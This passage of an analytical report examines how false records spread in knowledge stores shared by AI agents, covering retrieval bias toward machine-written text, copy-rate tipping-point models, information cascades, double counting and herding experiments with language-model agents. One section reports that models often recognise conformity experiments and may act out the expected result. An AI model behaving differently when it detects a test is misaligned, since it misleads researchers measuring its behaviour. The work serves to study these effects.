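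Later work suggests that perplexity is a poor explanation. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, checked whether the version in each pair that was more predictable to the retriever also got the higher score. It did so about half the time or less, which is no better than chance. A tendency that appears in an average over thousands of documents can be a poor predictor for any one of them.

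Xion and Nejdl found a more plausible cause in the training data. The earlier tests had mostly used retrievers already trained on MS MARCO. Before that training, the embedding model Contriever ranked the human version of a scientific abstract first for 28 percent of queries and the machine-rewritten version first for 23 percent. Afterwards, the figures were 24 and 31 percent. They report that MS MARCO training consistently shifts rankings towards machine-written text, but their results are more mixed. After training, seven of eight combinations of model and dataset ranked the rewrites first more often than the human versions, but in three of the eight, training had weakened or reversed the preference for rewrites.

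A larger study, *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five trained mainly on labelled examples favoured machine-written versions on every dataset. This preference persisted when the researchers lengthened the machine-written passages, which had tended to be shorter. General-purpose embedding models and models trained without labelled examples showed no consistent preference.

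Their explanation resembles the "[X]" experiment. Passages that people marked as relevant in MS MARCO are, on average, more predictable and use slightly more specific words than the rest of the collection. Machine-written passages differ from human ones in the same two ways, so a model that learns to recognise relevant passages also scores machine-written text slightly higher. Predictability can explain only a small part of this effect, since its correlation with the retrievers' scores was never stronger than −0.033, and Huang and colleagues accept that other features may contribute.

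This account suggests two remedies, and both worked in part. The first is to train the retriever to distinguish relevant passages only from passages marked as relevant to other queries. This reduced the average preference by about three-quarters but also made the retriever less accurate. The second, which needs no retraining, estimates the typical difference between the vectors of machine-written and human-written versions and removes that component from every passage's vector. This reduced the preference by 33 to 90 percent, depending on the retriever.

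Training can also strengthen the bias toward machine-written text. When Xion and Nejdl trained Contriever on human-written Wikipedia passages, it ranked the human version first for 42 percent of queries and the rewrite first for 15 percent. When they trained it on rewritten copies of the passages, it ranked the human version first for 22 percent and the rewrite first for 37 percent. A company that trained its search model on a wiki full of agents' pages might therefore make those pages easier to find and the human-written ones harder to find.

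The style effect is real for some retrievers, but it seems too small to explain the results in *Spiral of Silence*. When Huang and colleagues gave a BGE model equal numbers of human and machine-written versions from Natural Questions, the machine-written ones took about 54 percent of the top five, counting higher places more heavily. On several other datasets, the same model favoured human text. In *Spiral of Silence*, Chen and colleagues found that a BGE model gave generated documents 81 percent of the top five on Natural Questions. An obvious difference is that these documents were written to answer the questions, while Huang's machine-written versions were not. The collections also differed in other ways, so the gap between the two figures does not measure the effect of this difference alone. Chen and colleagues left open whether the cause was bias or real relevance. Later evidence points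 mostly to relevance, with a smaller contribution from style.

There is less evidence about language models that judge relevance directly, as some re-rankers do. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) reports that a model asked to grade relevance did not grade rewritten documents higher than the originals, although the test covered only one combination of rewriter and judge. Authorship labels may also matter, since *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* found that models told who wrote each source could favour those labelled as human-written.

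Keyword search may offer less protection in an agents' store than these experiments suggest, because most of them used queries written by people. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, also had GPT-4 rephrase the queries. BM25 and three similar formulas ranked human-written documents higher for human queries and machine-written documents higher for rephrased ones. The formulas favoured documents whose words resembled those of the query, regardless of who or what wrote them. Agents usually write their own search queries. An agent that searches for "refund eligibility period" may well find another agent's page with that heading before it finds a colleague's note beginning "How long people have to get their money back".

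## When a false record multiplies and when it is diluted

Search determines which records an agent sees, but the store changes only when the agent writes back to it. Contamination grows if false statements make up a larger share of the new records than of the old ones. If their share is smaller, the false records remain but make up less of the store. A short calculation shows which outcome to expect, and researchers have recently measured some of its inputs.

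### A model of one store

Suppose a store holds n records about one question, such as the shop's refund period, and a share f of them are false. An agent searches the store, answers the question and saves its answer as a new record. Let G(f) be the probability that this new record is false. The store then has n + 1 records, of which nf + G(f) are false on average, so the expected change in the false share is

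(nf + G(f)) / (n + 1) − f = (G(f) − f) / (n + 1)

Contamination therefore grows when G(f) is greater than f and shrinks when it is smaller.

Say the shop has 20 refund records and 6 of them give the wrong period, so f is 0.300. If the next record is false with probability 0.45, the expected share of false records rises to 0.307. If the probability is 0.20, the expected share falls to 0.295. An agent that is wrong 20% of the time still improves this store on average, because 30% of the existing records are wrong.

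As the store grows, each new record changes the share of false records less. If 60 of 200 records are false and the next one has a 0.45 probability of being false, adding it raises the expected share by less than 0.001.

G depends on what the search returns and how the agent reads it. The table gives G for five simple ways of reading, in a large store where each search returns three random records.

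| How the agent answers | G(0.3) | G(0.7) | False share over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the records and is wrong 10 percent of the time | 0.10 | 0.10 | Approaches 10 percent |
| Gives the false answer only if all three records do | 0.03 | 0.34 | Shrinks |
| Copies one of the three at random | 0.30 | 0.70 | No tendency either way |
| Follows the majority of the three | 0.22 | 0.78 | Shrinks from 0.3, grows from 0.7 |
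| Gives the false answer if any record does | 0.66 | 0.97 | Grows |

Following the majority is the only one of the five rules under which a store can drift towards all true or all false, depending on where it starts. The agent writes a false record when two or three of the retrieved records are false, which gives G(f) = 3f² − 2f³. This is an S-shaped curve that equals f when f is 0, 0.5 or 1. The tipping point is 0.5. Below it, G is smaller than f and the false share falls towards zero, while above it G is larger than f and the share rises towards one.

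Real agents also make new mistakes and occasionally correct old ones. If the agent departs from the majority 5 percent of the time, the end states move to about 6 and 94 percent false, and the tipping point stays at one half. These figures are all averages, so a store near the tipping point can reach either end state by chance, especially if it is small enough that a single record noticeably changes the share of false ones.

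### Measured copy rates

In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen and colleagues ran this loop with real models. Each run concerned one invented fact, such as the revenue of a company called Baldrix Holdings. The store began with ten records, and in most runs either one or nine of them gave a figure with one digit wrong. At each step, the search returned eight records at random and a model answered a plain question about the company. The system then saved the answer as a new record. The prompt didn't warn the model about errors. No records were removed, so the store held 160 after 150 steps.

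In their notation, k is the number of records retrieved (here 8), φ is the share of those that are false, and the copy function γ(φ) is the probability that the agent then states a false value. Averaging γ over all the searches that a store with false share f could produce gives γ_eff(f), which is their name for G(f). Their equation for the drift is

df/dt = (γ_eff(f) − f) / n

where n is the number of records in the store. This is the formula above with n in place of n + 1.

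The table shows γ, in percent, for the five open-weight models tested, by the number of false records among the eight retrieved. The figures come from runs on 44 invented facts that all began with nine false records in ten. A dash means fewer than 30 searches.

| Model | 1 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 3 | 5 | 3 | 10 | 93 | 100 |
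| Granite 4.1 8B | 1 | 13 | 27 | 59 | 86 | 100 |
| Ministral 8B | 3 | 4 | 21 | 71 | 86 | 100 |
| Phi-4 | 5 | 6 | 21 | 52 | 91 | 100 |
| Qwen3 8B | – | – | 54 | 88 | 90 | 100 |

All five models repeated the false figure when every record contained it, as expected, since they had no other information. When the records were evenly split, four of the five usually gave the true figure. Gemma kept giving the true figure even when six of the eight records were false, but stopped abruptly at seven.

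### Mostly true or mostly false

Chen and colleagues ran each model three times, starting with a store in which nine in ten records were false. Eight of the 15 runs ended with less than 31 percent of the store false, and the other seven ended with more than 51 percent false. They then repeated the experiment with 44 new facts per model. Of these 220 runs, 39 ended in the lower group, 173 in the upper group and 8 in between.

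The second experiment confirmed the gap but not the even split. The average final share of false records was 79 percent, but this is misleading because only 18 of the 220 runs ended within ten percentage points of it. Several runs in the upper group finished at or very near the maximum of 159 false records in 160.

The gap depends on the copy rate rising with the number of false records retrieved. When the researchers replaced the model with a biased coin flip that made each new record false 30 percent of the time, regardless of what was in the store, 113 of 300 runs ended in the middle.

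At Gemma's copy rates, much can depend on the first record it writes. The first search draws eight of the ten records, so it includes the only true one with probability 0.8. Gemma then writes a false record with probability 0.8 × 0.93 + 0.2 × 1.00, or 0.94, slightly more than the store's false share of 0.90. If it does, the probability that the next record is false is 0.95, and the store keeps moving towards the ceiling. But if Gemma writes the true figure, the store has two true records among 11. About half of searches then return both, and the probability of another false record drops to 0.51, well below the store's false share of 0.82.

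Two of the actual runs followed this pattern. In both, Gemma's first search returned seven false records and one true one. In one run, Gemma answered correctly and went on to write the true figure 148 times out of 150, and the store ended with 11 false records. In the other, it gave the false figure and never wrote the true one. In 12 of the first 15 runs, whether the false share had risen or fallen after two steps matched the final outcome. This may be why adding correct records early helped more than adding the same number late.

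The researchers also checked whether the copy function contains everything that matters about a model. They replaced each model with a random draw that followed its measured curve and counted how many simulated runs ended with at least half of the store false, which they call capture. With curves measured on the 44 facts, capture occurred in 61 percent of simulated runs for Gemma and 84 percent for Ministral, compared with 68 and 82 percent of the real runs. With a curve measured on only three facts, the simulated rate for Gemma was 9 percent. Copy rates therefore vary a good deal between facts, and a company that measured them on a few questions could badly misjudge how likely its own store is to be captured.

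Larger models did no better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended up captured in all 20 of its runs and GPT-4o in 14 of 20, although the researchers had predicted a rate below half. Neither was a leading model by late 2026, and current leading models might behave differently.

However, it isn't obvious that a better model should resist, because nine of the ten original records agreed, and a careful reader with no other information would also have believed them. The mistake comes later, when the reader treats 100 records as stronger evidence than ten, even though agents wrote the other 90 after reading the first ten.

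Storing several different falsehoods didn't protect the knowledge base either. In another experiment, the nine false records gave three different wrong figures. The figure the model copied first tended to displace the others, and 87 to 97 percent of runs with invented figures ended in capture.

A store made up mostly of false records can still contain the correct ones. The researchers built stores in which nine records in ten were false and asked each question eight times, with a new random search each time. Four models gave the true figure in 13 to 23 percent of single attempts, but for 63 to 75 percent of the questions, at least one of the eight attempts was correct. A fall in an agent's accuracy therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the correct records are gone. Repeating the question could reveal that the records disagree, but not which answer is right.

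### One false record among many

Most company stores presumably begin with mostly correct records, so the more practical question is what happens to a rare error. Suppose the false share f is very small. A random search that returns k records will include a false one with probability of about kf, and will hardly ever include two. If the agent makes no fresh mistakes, G(f) is then about kf × γ(1/k). This is greater than f when

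γ(1/k) > 1/k

With eight records per search, a rare falsehood spreads if agents repeat it more than 12.5 percent of the time when they see it beside seven correct records. With three records per search, the threshold is 33 percent. Reading more records is not necessarily safer. More correct records appear beside the false one, but the false one also turns up in more searches, so it can spread even if a smaller share of the agents that see it repeat it.

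Chen and colleagues tested this threshold on real facts, using 36 capitals from the public database Wikidata and two small models, Granite and Ministral. At the start, one in ten records in the store was false and named another real capital. In 353 of 360 runs, the false share rose when the copy rate for a single false record was above 12.5 percent and fell when it was below.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The researchers measured each copy rate in the same run whose direction it was supposed to predict, so they were partly describing the run rather than forecasting it. Only about 19 of the 360 runs ended captured, so always predicting a fall would probably have been nearly as accurate.

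With invented facts, by contrast, half of the 20 runs that began with one false record in ten ended captured. Gemma's copy rate for a single false record, measured in the runs that started mostly false, was only 3 percent, so a lone falsehood should have faded almost every time. Starting with more false records raised the share of captured runs only modestly, to 70 percent with three in ten, 75 percent with five and 68 percent with nine.

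A plausible explanation is that models arbitrarily favour some numbers over similar ones. In an invented world, one revenue figure is true and the other false only because the researchers decided so. A model that favoured one of the two, perhaps because of a particular digit, would therefore favour the false figure about half the time. It would then readily copy a single false record on some topics and ignore it on others. An average copy rate from runs that began with mostly false records would hide this variation, because in those runs a search returns a single false record mainly when the model already favoured the true figure.

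Chen and colleagues don't test this explanation, but they did find that in one set of runs, the topic accounted for 69 percent of the variation in outcomes and the model for 14 percent. All five models ended with contaminated stores on the same four topics and clean stores on the other five.

If the explanation is right, an odd preference contributed to some of the captures, along with the repeated records. Company facts could have the same problem, since "14 days" and "30 days" are equally plausible to a model that was never given the terms of sale.

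### What the model already knows

A model that knows the answer can add true records to a store that has none. Chen and colleagues tested how well the model knew each capital by asking for it ten times with an empty store. They then measured the copy rate, which is how often the model named a false capital when all eight retrieved records were false. The copy rate was 0.711 for the third of cases in which the model knew least and 0.411 for the third in which it knew most.

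In the store model, this difference can decide the outcome. If an agent states a falsehood only 41 percent of the time when every record supports it, G stays near or below 0.41 however contaminated the store is, so a store that is 90 percent false will tend to recover. Consistent with this, only about 17 percent of the real-fact runs ended captured when nine of the ten starting records were false. For the same two models, 70 and 82 percent of the runs on invented facts ended captured.

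Knowledge may not be the only reason for this difference. Even for the real capitals the models knew least about, the copy rate was 0.70, compared with 1.00 for invented figures in the same experiment. Chen and colleagues couldn't account for the rest of the gap.

Other researchers study the same question without the loop, by giving a model text that contradicts what it learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) calls this context-memory conflict and distinguishes it from inter-context conflict, in which the retrieved texts contradict one another. According to *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models often stuck to memorised facts even when given text that contradicted them. But in recent tests, models have more often followed the text.

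In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) gave models 3,629 questions about dated news events, each with a passage supporting a wrong answer. Some events happened before the models' knowledge cutoff, the date their training data ends, and others after it. The baseline prompt let the model use the passage and its own knowledge. The Verify prompt told it to check the passage's reliability, then answer from the passage or decline. The table shows how often each model adopted the planted answer, in percent.

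| Model | Before cutoff, baseline | Before cutoff, Verify | After cutoff, baseline | After cutoff, Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80 | 87 | 93 | 89 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81 | 87 | 89 | 77 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82 | 92 | 94 | 94 |
| GPT-5.1 | 43 | 75 | 92 | 91 |
| o4-mini | 34 | 87 | 81 | 94 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | – | 72 | 61 |

With the baseline prompt, GPT-5.1 and o4-mini rejected the false passage more than half the time when the event came before their training cutoff. For later events, they usually accepted it, like the other models. A shop's refund period is more like the later events, because the model probably didn't learn it in training.

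The Verify prompt, which asked models to check their source, made every model worse on the earlier events, apparently because it also told them to answer from the passage, which gave the passage priority over their own knowledge. To separate these two instructions, Lai and Huang compared four prompts on 902 recent questions. Giving the passage priority without asking for a check raised adoption of the false answer, and adding the check lowered it again in all five models tested.

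The Verify prompt also did harm when the passage was true, lowering GPT-5.1's accuracy on events before the cutoff from 92 to 63 percent, almost entirely because the model declined to answer. A model given this instruction can therefore reject good evidence while still accepting bad evidence.

A different prompt warned the model about misleading passages and told it to trust its own knowledge first. It restored between 83 and 99 percent of the correct answers about earlier events that had been lost under the Verify prompt, and it changed accuracy with true passages by less than one percentage point. This approach is useful for well-known facts, but less so for a company's own rules, which the model knows little about.

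Newer models still follow misleading context. *When Context Misleads* (2026) tested several leading models on prompts with misleading content that conflicted with reality. Even the best of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, followed the misleading context in 40 percent of its answers and reality in 50 percent. Among Qwen3 base models, larger ones were generally worse at resisting misleading context. The misleading content was mainly worked examples, which may influence a model differently from a retrieved document.

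A misleading record can also produce errors that differ from the falsehood it contains. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) gave three small models false passages and examined the 2,350 cases in which they answered instead of declining. About 60 percent of the answers repeated the planted falsehood, 36 percent gave some other wrong answer, and 4 percent were correct. If agents saved such answers, searching the store for the original falsehood would miss many of the errors it had caused.

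The FutureBench test gave the model one passage at a time, so it measures copying when all the retrieved evidence is false. It can't show how one false record affects the model's answer when it is retrieved with seven true ones, which matters more for a store that is still mostly correct.

### Random search and ranked search

Chen and colleagues used random search in most of their experiments because it simplified the calculations. Real systems rank records, and ranking changed the results considerably. In stores of invented facts that started with one false record in ten, 53 percent of runs ended captured under random search, but only 3 percent did when an embedding model ranked the records. In stores that started with nine false records in ten, ranking raised the share from 93 to 100 percent.

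Under random search, the agent sees a different mixture of records each time, and a lucky or unlucky draw can change the store's direction. But the embedding model kept returning the same records, in one check the same eight on 59 consecutive steps. New records then had little effect on what the agent read, so the store usually stayed on the side where it had started.

The true and false records matched the query almost equally well, so ranking did not help by picking out the true ones. BM25 could not distinguish them at all and returned the oldest records on the topic.

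When the search removed duplicates from its ranked results, returning only one record for each distinct figure, 90 percent of the runs that started with one false record in ten ended captured. The agent no longer saw that most of the records gave the true figure. This version also filled the empty places with irrelevant records, which may have contributed. The result still suggests that removing duplicates can backfire when the repeated records are correct and independent.

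All the records in these stores had the same form and differed only in the figure they gave. In a company wiki, a new page written to answer a question may well rank above older pages, as machine-written documents did in *Spiral of Silence*. New records would then enter the retrieved set quickly, and ranking would not protect a mostly correct store as it did here. Nobody seems to have measured copy rates and ranking together in a store of wiki pages like these.

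### Stores that replace records

A store that overwrites records can behave quite differently. Suppose that in each round a correct record becomes false with probability a, and a false record becomes correct with probability b. The false share stops changing, on average, when as many records go wrong as are put right:

(1 − f)a = fb, so f = a / (a + b)

If 2 percent of correct records go wrong in each round and 8 percent of false ones become correct, the store settles at 20 percent false, whatever share was false at the start. A store that is 90 percent false would fall to about 44 percent after 10 rounds and 29 percent after 20. There is no tipping point, and a temporary burst of errors has no permanent effect.

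In *RoMeRL*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this result for agent memory. If the chance of going wrong is at most a and the chance of correction is at least b, the long-run false share is at most a / (a + b). (They write these probabilities as γ and λ, and their γ is unrelated to the copy function.) Their system keeps at most four records of past attempts at each task, including the most efficient success and the latest failure, and replaces old attempts with new ones.

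The researchers planted noise in 10 percent of the records and let the system run for ten rounds of operating-system tasks. At the end, 0.15 percent of the records were noisy, compared with 1.02 percent in MemRL, a system that keeps every attempt. MemRL's figure is about what dilution alone would produce if each round added as many records as the first, so the growing store also limited the noise fairly well. The agents' success rates were also close, at 82 percent with replacement and 79 percent without.

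The test shows that both designs can reduce noise that is added once. It is weaker evidence about a loop in which agents keep writing new errors. Yang and colleagues also did not estimate a and b, because that would require comparing the agent's performance with and without individual records.

Replacement can also fail to remove a bad record that appears useful. Memory systems of this kind raise the score of every record the agent retrieved before a success, so an irrelevant or misleading record can gain credit when the agent happens to retrieve it beside a good one. When the researchers made MemRL try neglected records more often, noisy records received 7.2 score increases on average instead of 3.7.

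More importantly, the steady share depends on a and b staying roughly constant as contamination changes. They may not, if agents correct records by reading other records in the same store. Suppose an agent replaces one record, chosen at random, with its own answer. The old record was false with probability f and the new one is false with probability G(f), so the expected change in the false share is

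(G(f) − f) / n

A fixed-size store that replaces old records has the same tipping points as the append-only store, but it is worse in two respects. Its number of records, n, does not grow, so changes do not slow down, and the last true record can disappear. Chen and colleagues' ceiling does not apply to it.

Overwriting therefore makes correction possible, but the share of false records stays steady because corrections come from a source outside the loop. If the shop's agents check refund pages against other wiki pages, they will correct fewer errors as the wrong period spreads. The correction rate need not fall if they check against the terms of sale instead, however many pages list 14 days.

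## Information cascades among agents

In most of the experiments on copy rates, the agent had no evidence except what was in the store. A working agent often has evidence of its own, such as a customer's email or a log file. Since the early 1990s, economists have studied what happens when people with private evidence decide one after another and can see earlier decisions. Many people in a row can make the same mistake even when each of them reasons correctly.

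### How a cascade starts

In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) describes 100 people who choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. Before anyone considers the tips they have received, A has a 51 percent chance of being the better one. Each person has one private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine tips favour B, but the person whose tip favours A chooses first and goes to A.

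The second person can work out what the first tip was. It cancels out her own, so she goes by the initial odds and also picks A. She would have picked A whatever her tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position. All 100 people end up at A, although their tips taken together make it almost certain that B is better. If the second person had followed her own tip, everyone after her would have chosen B. Banerjee calls the harm her choice does to later people the herd externality.

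*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines an informational cascade as a situation in which a person's action no longer depends on their private signal. Its simplest model also applies to agents. Suppose that agents record the shop's refund period in turn. The two possible periods, 14 and 30 days, are equally likely at the outset, and the true one is 30. Each agent has private evidence that is right with probability p, here 0.7, and can see the earlier records but not the evidence behind them. An agent whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

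The first agent records whatever its evidence suggests. The second does the same if its evidence agrees with the first record, and otherwise tosses a coin. What the third agent does depends on the two records it finds:

- Both records are right with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2), or 0.595.
- Both are wrong with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2), or 0.195.
- They disagree with probability 0.21. They then cancel out, and the third agent is in the same position as the first.

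If the first two records agree, the third agent copies them even when its own evidence points the other way. Its evidence cancels out the first record, and the second record, which may have been a coin toss, is still slightly more likely to be right than wrong, so the agent is 57 percent confident in the answer it copies. Because the third agent would have copied in any case, its record gives the fourth agent no new information. The fourth agent therefore copies too, as do all the agents after it.

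The chance of ending in a wrong cascade is therefore 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.595), or about 25 percent. The general formula is

(1 − p)(2 − p) / (2(1 − p + p²))

Adding agents hardly changes this, because cascades start early. The chance that no cascade has begun is 4 percent after four agents and 0.04 percent after ten. If 25 agents pooled their evidence instead, the majority would be right about 98 percent of the time.

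If an agent with evenly balanced evidence always recorded the answer its own private signal suggested, instead of tossing a coin, the chance of a wrong cascade would fall from 25 to 16 percent. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule, and in its model a cascade begins once the earlier decisions support one answer more strongly than a single private signal could.

Small differences in accuracy also matter. Suppose the first agent's evidence is right 71 percent of the time and everyone else's 70 percent. Every later agent then defers to the first, so the whole line is wrong 29 percent of the time. This could happen in a store where a slightly stronger model writes the first page on each subject. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that the best-informed people should ideally decide last, but they find it hard to see how that order would arise by itself.

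Cascades are also fragile. In the refund example, an agent that understood the process would be about 75 percent confident in the shared answer whether it found three matching records or 3,000, because only the first few add evidence. A single public report against that answer is enough to make the next agent use its own private evidence again, even if the report is slightly less reliable than that private evidence.

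Occasional public evidence can therefore help a great deal. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that if signals are right 75 percent of the time, the chance of being in the correct cascade after 1,000 people is 81 percent. An average of one public release of information per 1,000 people raises this to 86 percent, and an average of ten raises it to 98 percent. But a very unreliable report released before anyone has decided can leave some people worse off, because it makes the early decisions less informative.

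A store can avoid some of the problem by recording evidence as well as conclusions. A page that gives only the refund period, 14 days, is like a decision in the model. If the page also quotes the customer's email that suggested 14 days, later agents can weigh the email themselves. Bikhchandani and colleagues find that when people can see earlier signals, and not only earlier decisions, contrary evidence keeps accumulating and eventually overturns a wrong consensus.

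Another option is to keep the first few decision makers from seeing each other's choices, which Banerjee shows can benefit everyone on average. If five agents in the refund example answered without reading the store, their majority would be right 84 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the cascade.

These figures all depend on the agents' private evidence being independent. That is less likely when the agents sharing a store run on the same model or search the same documents, since they may then make the same mistakes. For example, the GPT-5.4 models that re-graded Claude Haiku's answers tended to err where Haiku had. Five agents with the same wrong evidence would agree even if they hadn't read each other's work, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they were right.

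### Copies counted as separate evidence

The decision makers in these models never give earlier decisions too much weight, because they know which ones carried evidence and which were imitation. An agent that finds five matching wiki pages usually can't tell which are copies. If it treats copies as independent reports, as the shop's chat agent did, it makes a different mistake, called double counting.

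The error grows quickly with the number of copies. Suppose that two answers start out equally likely and that each report is right with probability p, again 0.7. Then n matching independent reports give a belief of

pⁿ / (pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ)

With five reports, this is about 98.6 percent. But if four of the five are copies of the first, the correct figure is still 70 percent.

| Matching reports | Belief if independent (percent) | Belief if all are copies of one (percent) |
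|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 70 |
| 2 | 84.5 | 70 |
| 3 | 92.7 | 70 |
| 5 | 98.6 | 70 |
| 10 | 99.98 | 70 |

Some records fall between independent reports and plain copies. In the refund example, the second agent might have contradicted the first, so its agreement is some evidence. It multiplies the odds by 1.3, compared with 2.3 for an independent report and 1 for a plain copy.

Double counting also makes cascades, which are normally fragile, hard to break. If an agent finds ten copies of one report and a single contrary report of the same quality, it should consider the two answers equally likely. If it counts the copies separately, it will put the odds at about 2,000 to 1 in favour of the copied answer, and it would need nine more contrary reports to return to even odds.

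Intelligence analysts call this problem circular reporting. One agency passes a claim to another, which repeats it, and the first agency takes the repetition as confirmation. Engineers who combine readings from networks of sensors call it data incest. Suppose a radar station estimates a ship's position and sends the estimate to a second station, which has no reading of its own and sends the same estimate back. If the first station averages the two as though they were independent, its calculated error variance halves, although it has no new information. After ten such exchanges, the estimated position is unchanged, but the calculated variance is less than a thousandth of the true one.

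In social learning, "data incest" refers to opinions that reach a person by several routes. If Ann tells Bob and Carol what she saw, and both tell David, he may count Ann's evidence twice even though nobody has sent anything back to her. To correct for this, David needs to know where Bob and Carol got their information, which he can't learn from their opinions alone.

### Songs in parallel worlds

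In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested how far agents follow one another when each agent's choice adds to the signal that later agents see. They adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people listened to unfamiliar songs in parallel online markets and could download the ones they liked. In some markets, people could see how often others had downloaded each song.

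An AI music generator wrote 48 songs for the new experiment, and the agents saw only the titles and lyrics. Each agent had an invented age, gender, country and taste in music. It chose four titles, read their lyrics and decided which of the four to recommend. Each recommendation added one to the song's count before the next agent took its turn.

For each of 13 models, the researchers ran one independent world of 1,440 agents who saw no counts, and 16 influence worlds of 720 agents each. In eight of the influence worlds, the agents saw the counts beside song titles in random order (weak influence). In the other eight, the most recommended songs also came first in the list (strong influence). The experiment used 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in all.

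Every model's recommendations moved away from those in its independent world. On average, the divergence was about nine times as large as in the human data under weak influence and four times as large under strong influence. The measure is Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when songs have the same shares of recommendations in both worlds. It rises faster than the shift in shares, so nine times the divergence doesn't mean nine times as much copying. For example, if two songs would each get half of the recommendations from independent agents, a split of 80 to 20 is three times as large a shift as 60 to 40, but it has more than nine times the divergence.

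The parallel worlds also ended up with different favourites, which suggests that chance differences in early choices mattered. A song's popularity among the first 30 agents predicted its later popularity better than its appeal in the independent world did. This held for all 13 models under strong influence and for 12 of them under weak influence.

Models that reason at length before answering were less affected. The other models diverged 2.4 times as far under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. GPT-5 came close to the human figure under strong influence, while the small Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far as people did. Models with higher scores on a composite test of capability diverged less, with a correlation of −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the latter narrowly missed statistical significance. The leading models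 of late 2026 are stronger than any in the experiment and may be influenced less on a task this simple.

But more capable models did not reliably correct themselves. The researchers split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and compared each half with the ranking in the independent world. In the human data, the later half was closer to the independent ranking in 15 of 16 worlds. The correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. In the model data, the correlation rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. People's own tastes apparently kept adding information, which doesn't happen in a true cascade. The agents might also have corrected themselves in a longer run.

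Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with people is only qualitative. The human participants heard the music, chose how many songs to try and downloaded the ones they liked, whereas the agents read lyrics, always chose four songs and made recommendations. People in the weak-influence markets also saw the songs in a grid rather than a list. Only a matched experiment with human participants could show how much of the gap comes from these differences.

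The songs have no correct ranking either, so the experiment measures how far agents' choices shifted, not how often they were wrong. An agent that recommends songs to strangers may reasonably consider popularity. The result applies most directly to stores that display agreement or rank entries by it, such as OpenKAGE, where a merging agent notes how many sources have confirmed a lesson.

### A redesigned test of herding

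Some apparent herding may come from the way researchers set up their tests. For example, a model that recognises a test of conformity may act out the textbook result. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) audits 576 studies that simulate social behaviour with language models. It checks six features, including whether the agents really interact, whether the prompt pushes them towards the expected result, and whether they can recognise the experiment. Six recent models identified the experiment from its instructions in 65 percent of cases. For 84 percent of the studies of conformity and peer influence, at least half of the models identified the experiment.

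The auditors repeated one such test, in which the prompt gave a model a multiple-choice question and stated how many other agents had chosen each option. In their redesigned version, the model talked with other agents instructed to favour a particular option and had to infer their views from four turns of conversation. They ran both versions on 2,152 questions with GPT-4o-mini. Herding was weaker in the redesigned version and disappeared in some configurations.

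The reported odds ratio of 1.54 indicates a moderate difference. If the model switched to the favoured option 40 percent of the time in the redesigned version, for example, it would have switched about 51 percent of the time in the original. It isn't clear how the researchers calculated the ratio, because the statistical model in the paper's methods section has no term for the two versions. They also tested only one small model, and replacing the counts with a conversation changed several things at once.

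The audit gives good reason to doubt that simulated herds resemble human ones. It is a weaker objection to concerns about shared stores, because it excludes studies that examine only how a group of machines behaves. It also counts changes to a shared environment as genuine interaction, which would include the recommendation counts in the song experiment. An agent in a company may really read that three sources confirm a lesson, much as the model in the original test read how many others had chosen an option. The redesigned test suggests that the agent would be less swayed if it had to gather the same agreement from ordinary pages.

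Hashemi and colleagues cite a comparison of 23 models in which methods that helped a model resist mistaken peers generally also made it less willing to accept correct ones. Reasoning improved both abilities when the model could derive the answer. But the trade-off remained on other questions, including short factual ones, and an agent can't derive a fact like a shop's refund period by reasoning.

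### Predicting a cascade from one agent

If herding depends so much on presentation, we can learn little about a particular system from general figures. An alternative is to measure how one agent responds and use that to calculate what a group would do. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) does this for the sharing of political posts.

The researchers put 1,000 agents, all running on a small Mistral model, on simulated social networks. Each agent saw a post and how many of the accounts it followed supported the post, then decided whether to share it. They also queried single agents 200 times for each combination of post, number of contacts (k) and number of contacts that had shared the post (m). This gave them f(m, k), the probability that an agent shares the post.

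This probability varied even when the proportion of contacts who had shared a post stayed the same. An agent shared a post at most 1 percent of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts had shared it, but between 20 and 94 percent of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. Content mattered most when an agent followed few accounts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it 82 percent of the time if it was the post supporting gun ownership, but at most 23 percent of the time if it was any of the other three. On a sparse network, the gun ownership post could spread from 1.6 percent of the agents to 73 percent.

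Predictions based on the full measurements closely matched the simulated cascades, including how many initial sharers were needed to set off a large one. Predictions that ignored how many contacts each agent had were often wrong, especially on networks where a few agents had very many.

Chen and colleagues measured the copy function with eight records per search, so it may not hold for searches that return more or fewer. An agent that sees two false records among eight may not respond like one that sees ten among 40, although the share is the same. A company that changes how many records its search returns would need to measure the function again.

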